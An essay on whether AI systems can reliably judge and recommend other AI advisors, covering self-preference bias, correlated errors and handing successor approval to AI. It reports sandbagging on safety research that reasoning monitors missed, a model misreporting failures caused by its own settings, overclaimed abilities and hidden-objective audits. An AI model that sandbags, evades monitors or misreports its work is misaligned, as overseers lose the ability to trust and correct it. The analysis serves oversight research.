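In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues compared how well models answered questions with how well they judged answers. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge and programming, and all had known answers. The models that answered best were also the best judges. This supports the idea that A's knowledge of income tax would help it choose another income tax advisor.

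The connection looks weaker where there is no answer to check against. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models plan experiments on eight open-ended problems typical of advanced AI research. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI agent wrote the code for every model. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best attempts by human experts. It needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost per run.

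Some of the difference may be general progress, since Opus 5.5 is a later model than Opus 5, which scored near chance on TASTE. But the tasks also differ. A model that plans experiments sees each result and can correct its next step, while a model that compares proposals has only the text. An advisor may therefore recommend much better after trying several systems on test questions than after reading their descriptions, so Alice should ask A which it did.

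Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. At Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, saw almost the reverse. Their models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. The results may differ because running an experiment exposes faults that can go unnoticed in a study design on paper. In both cases, the models' skill at one part of research was a poor guide to their skill at another.

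A system can also be a good judge without being especially good at the work itself. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reports a survey in which 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that AI models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Leading models agreed only weakly with the ratings, and instructing them to act as a scientist barely helped. A fairly small model, trained further on the scientists' ratings, beat the leading ones by up to 27 percent and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. Alice's best recommender might likewise be a modest system trained on many records of how advisors performed, rather than the most capable advisor available.

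Such a system would copy the faults of the people who rated the examples. The scientists in Evans's survey gave higher ratings to ideas that resembled their own.

### Favouring similar systems

AI judges have a comparable bias. Shashwat Goel and colleagues studied it in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Their measure of similarity depends on the mistakes two models share, because two good models will agree on most questions simply by being right. In simplified form, it is

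similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of questions correctly, and each question has four options. If their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓, or about 65 percent, of the time. If they actually agree 85 percent of the time, their similarity is (0.85 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. The full version of the measure uses the probability each model assigns to every option instead of only its final answer.

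Goel and colleagues then had models grade other models' answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy.

This bias can arise without any intent to deceive. If A and B both wrongly treat a tax relief as expired, A will mark B's mistake as correct. A system with different training might give Alice the right answer and get a lower mark for it. Hiding the candidates' names from A would not help much, because A would still mark answers that share its mistake as correct.

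A judge's preference for its own work can be justified if that work is better. Chen and colleagues used questions with known answers to separate justified from unjustified preference, and found that much of the preference shown by capable models was justified. Unjustified preference appeared mainly on questions the judge had itself got wrong. Stronger models got fewer questions wrong, but showed a more pronounced unjustified preference when they did. Having the judge reason at length before deciding reduced this preference.

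The candidates' descriptions could also influence A's choice. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Walter Laurito and colleagues asked models to choose between two products, research papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models tended to choose the option a language model had described, and did so more than human participants. This should worry Alice if she asks A to choose between another AI system and a human accountant based on how each describes its services.

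The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra is skilled at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even if this isn't what the user wanted. This is an impression from use and hasn't been measured. But if developers train systems against AI graders, a recommender similar to those graders may choose the systems that have best learned to get high ratings from them.

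### Tests of choosing another AI system

Epoch AI's experiments include one case of a model testing other models. Hong and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to run a small pilot experiment. Astra set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22 percent of runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, although its own settings had caused them.

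A recommender that made this mistake would steer Alice away from a good advisor without meaning to mislead her. The mistake could also favour one candidate over another, since a low limit hurts a system that reasons at length more than one that answers immediately. If A tells Alice that B failed its test, she should ask to see some of B's answers, including any blank ones.

Published scores can also mislead a recommender. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, but none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. A recommender that relied only on the index could tell Alice which model ranked first, but not whether its work would be good enough for her.

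Programs called routers are already used every day to read questions and decide which AI model should answer each one. In *RouteLLM* (2024), Isaac Ong and colleagues trained routers to send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. In some tests this more than halved the cost without lowering the quality of the answers. These results show that software can learn to recommend models when it has only two familiar candidates and plenty of examples. Alice's problem is harder, since A may have to judge a system it has never seen.

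A router can also fail without the user knowing. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that chose between a faster model and one that reasoned for longer. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the router had been broken for part of the day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Users had reached the right company and product, but the router choosing a model for them was not working.

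A direct test of recommending would give a system a question and a list of advisors, let it choose one, and then mark the chosen advisor's answer. The raw mark would depend heavily on how good the advisors were, so the result should be compared with random choice and with the best choice available:

score = (result − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

Suppose three advisors get 90, 75 and 60 percent of tax questions right. Choosing among them at random would average 75 percent. If a recommender's choices average 84 percent, it gains 9 of the 15 points possible above random choice, a score of 0.6. A recommender could score 1 here by always naming the advisor with the best overall record, so the test should include subjects on which different advisors do best. The test would also need some advisors from the recommender's own developer, to show whether it favours them.

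### Cheating and honest advice

A competent recommender may still give dishonest advice. Alice could look at how often a system cheats on its own tasks, but this would be only indirect evidence about its recommendations. An agent that cheats on a task usually gets a better result for itself, whereas A may recommend B dishonestly for another reason, such as instructions to favour its operator's partners. A system could follow those instructions while being honest in its own tasks. Another could cheat on programming tests because its training rewarded passing them, yet have no reason to mislead anyone about other advisors. A low measured rate of cheating could also mean that a system recognised the tests or cheated in ways the testers did not detect.

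Honesty can vary by subject within one system. According to SnipVote's *GPT-6 Astra sabotages AI safety efforts* (2026), a digest of machine-written summaries, OpenAI found that this model completed 40 percent fewer tasks when they were presented as safety research than as work on AI capabilities. The model invented obstacles and abandoned solutions that worked, and the monitors that read its reasoning did not detect this. So Alice should not apply an average rate of cheating to every request. A system might recommend tax advisors honestly but quietly do worse when asked to choose a safety tester.

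An advisor may also misreport its own ability. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of that method's gains. The paper's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". If A asks B whether it can handle foreign earnings and passes the answer on to Alice, she receives B's opinion of itself as if it were A's.

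### When three AI advisors agree

PGP requires several introducers when each is only marginally trusted, and Alice could do the same with AI advisors. She might accept a recommendation only if three systems she trusts marginally all make it. This helps much less if the systems make the same mistakes, as in the earlier calculation about human introducers and a shared forged passport.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues measured shared mistakes among more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. With four options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same design shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs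 differed.

To see how this could affect Alice's rule, suppose she asks three models which of four advisors to use. Three quarters of her choices are easy, and each model gets 95 percent of them right. The rest are hard, and each model gets 35 percent of them right, which makes each model right 80 percent of the time overall. The models pick one wrong advisor more often than the others, so when two models are both wrong, they name the same advisor 60 percent of the time. Otherwise, the models' answers are independent within each group of choices.

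| Case | One model is right | Three models that agree are right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, random mistakes | 80% | 99.8% |
| Shared difficulties, all choices | 80% | 96% |
| Shared difficulties, hard choices only | 35% | 26% |

Across all choices, agreement among the three models is still useful, though they are wrong together about 25 times as often as independent models would be. On hard choices, relying on agreement makes things worse. About half of the models' answers name the tempting wrong advisor and only 35 percent name the right one, so three models that agree have probably all made the same mistake. Alice needs a recommender most for hard choices, but she would rarely notice the problem from her overall record because most of her choices are easy.

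The split between easy and hard choices is invented, and Kim and colleagues tested answers to exam questions, not recommendations. Alice could estimate her own figures by giving the three models choices whose outcomes she knows and counting how often they give the same wrong answer.

Alice could also make the recommendations more independent. Choosing models from three developers is a reasonable start, though the results of Kim and colleagues suggest that it won't be enough for the strongest models. It should help more if each recommender uses different evidence. One system could test the candidates on questions with known answers, another could search for complaints and past incidents, and a human accountant could read a few of the answers. Each should reply before seeing the others' choices. If all three start from the same published ranking, she has only one independent opinion, that of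 the ranking's author.

Evans's survey gives some reason to hope that models will become more varied. Models that reasoned before answering explored a wider range of ideas than those that didn't, which produced a narrow set of similar ones. More varied ideas don't guarantee fewer shared errors, but a recommender that considers more candidates might find one that others missed.

### Letting an AI system vouch for its successors

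Developers face a larger version of Alice's choice when they decide whether an AI system should help build and approve the next one. In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), Josh Clymer argued that safety researchers should aim to replace themselves with AI systems they have good reason to trust, instead of trying to make far more capable systems safe without such help. People would have to judge only systems about as capable as human experts, and those systems could then deal with successors that people might be unable to judge.

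An argument of this kind needs four premises:

1. The first system judges possible successors at least as well as the people who would otherwise do it.
2. It reports its judgments honestly.
3. It will continue to do both after the handover, when people check less of its work.
4. Each successor it approves will meet the same conditions when choosing the next.

Premise 1 is easier to satisfy because the comparison is with people, who are poor judges too. The researchers who rated proposals for TASTE initially agreed only 53 percent of the time. An AI system could also test successors by experiment, which is closer to what Opus 5.5 did well. However, no model has come close to the researchers' score on TASTE, and a system that judges its own successor is in the worst position to avoid similarity bias, because the two may share data and methods, and therefore mistakes.

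The finding about GPT-6 Astra weakens premise 2 most, because vetting a successor is safety research, and that model covertly did worse on safety research. A better-trained model might not share the fault, but developers would have to show this for that work specifically, since a low rate of cheating on other tasks would not be enough.

For premise 3, developers have to infer how a system will behave after the handover from its behaviour in tests. If the system can tell when it is being tested, even a perfect test record is weak evidence. Developers could make the handover less abrupt by continuing to check a random share of its decisions, but only where someone can still recognise a bad one.

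The fourth premise involves a chain of systems, each choosing its successor, so small doubts accumulate. If each system has a 95 percent chance of choosing a successor that meets the conditions, the chance that ten choices in a row succeed is about 60 percent. Supporters can reply that better systems should also be better judges, so the risk may shrink at each step, which is plausible for competence. But once a dishonest system enters the chain, greater skill makes it better at choosing successors that share its aims and at hiding that it has done so.

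Redwood Research's later work on deferring to AI systems treats scheming, alignment and competence as separate requirements. This avoids one weakness in a simple version of the argument, which would let a developer offset doubts about a system's honesty by pointing to its excellent research.

Even if the argument is sound, someone still has to rate the first system as a judge, and that person may be unable to tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. Collecting more results is slow. A developer would need about 600 checked recommendations from each of two recommenders to reliably distinguish one that is right 77 percent of the time from one that is right 70 percent of the time. TASTE has 92 pairs, and the experts who supplied its answers often disagreed.

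The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this difficulty in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), where he distinguishes evaluating a system's output from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who can't tell whether a recommendation is right may still be able to find out how the system was trained, whether it ran the tests it described, and whether it behaves honestly on questions with known answers. He expects research that experiments can check to be easier to automate than conceptual work that depends on argument. Choosing a successor involves both kinds of work, since a developer can measure how often a model cheats in tests but has to rely on argument to predict what it would do with more power.

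Developers can also test the first system on cases where they know the answer. They could train several models, give some of them a hidden fault, and see whether it recommends the sound ones. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a similar test with human investigators in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The team that failed could use the model but had no access to its weights or training data, which is also Alice's position with most advisors. A system that passed the developers' test would earn some trust as a recommender, although a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.
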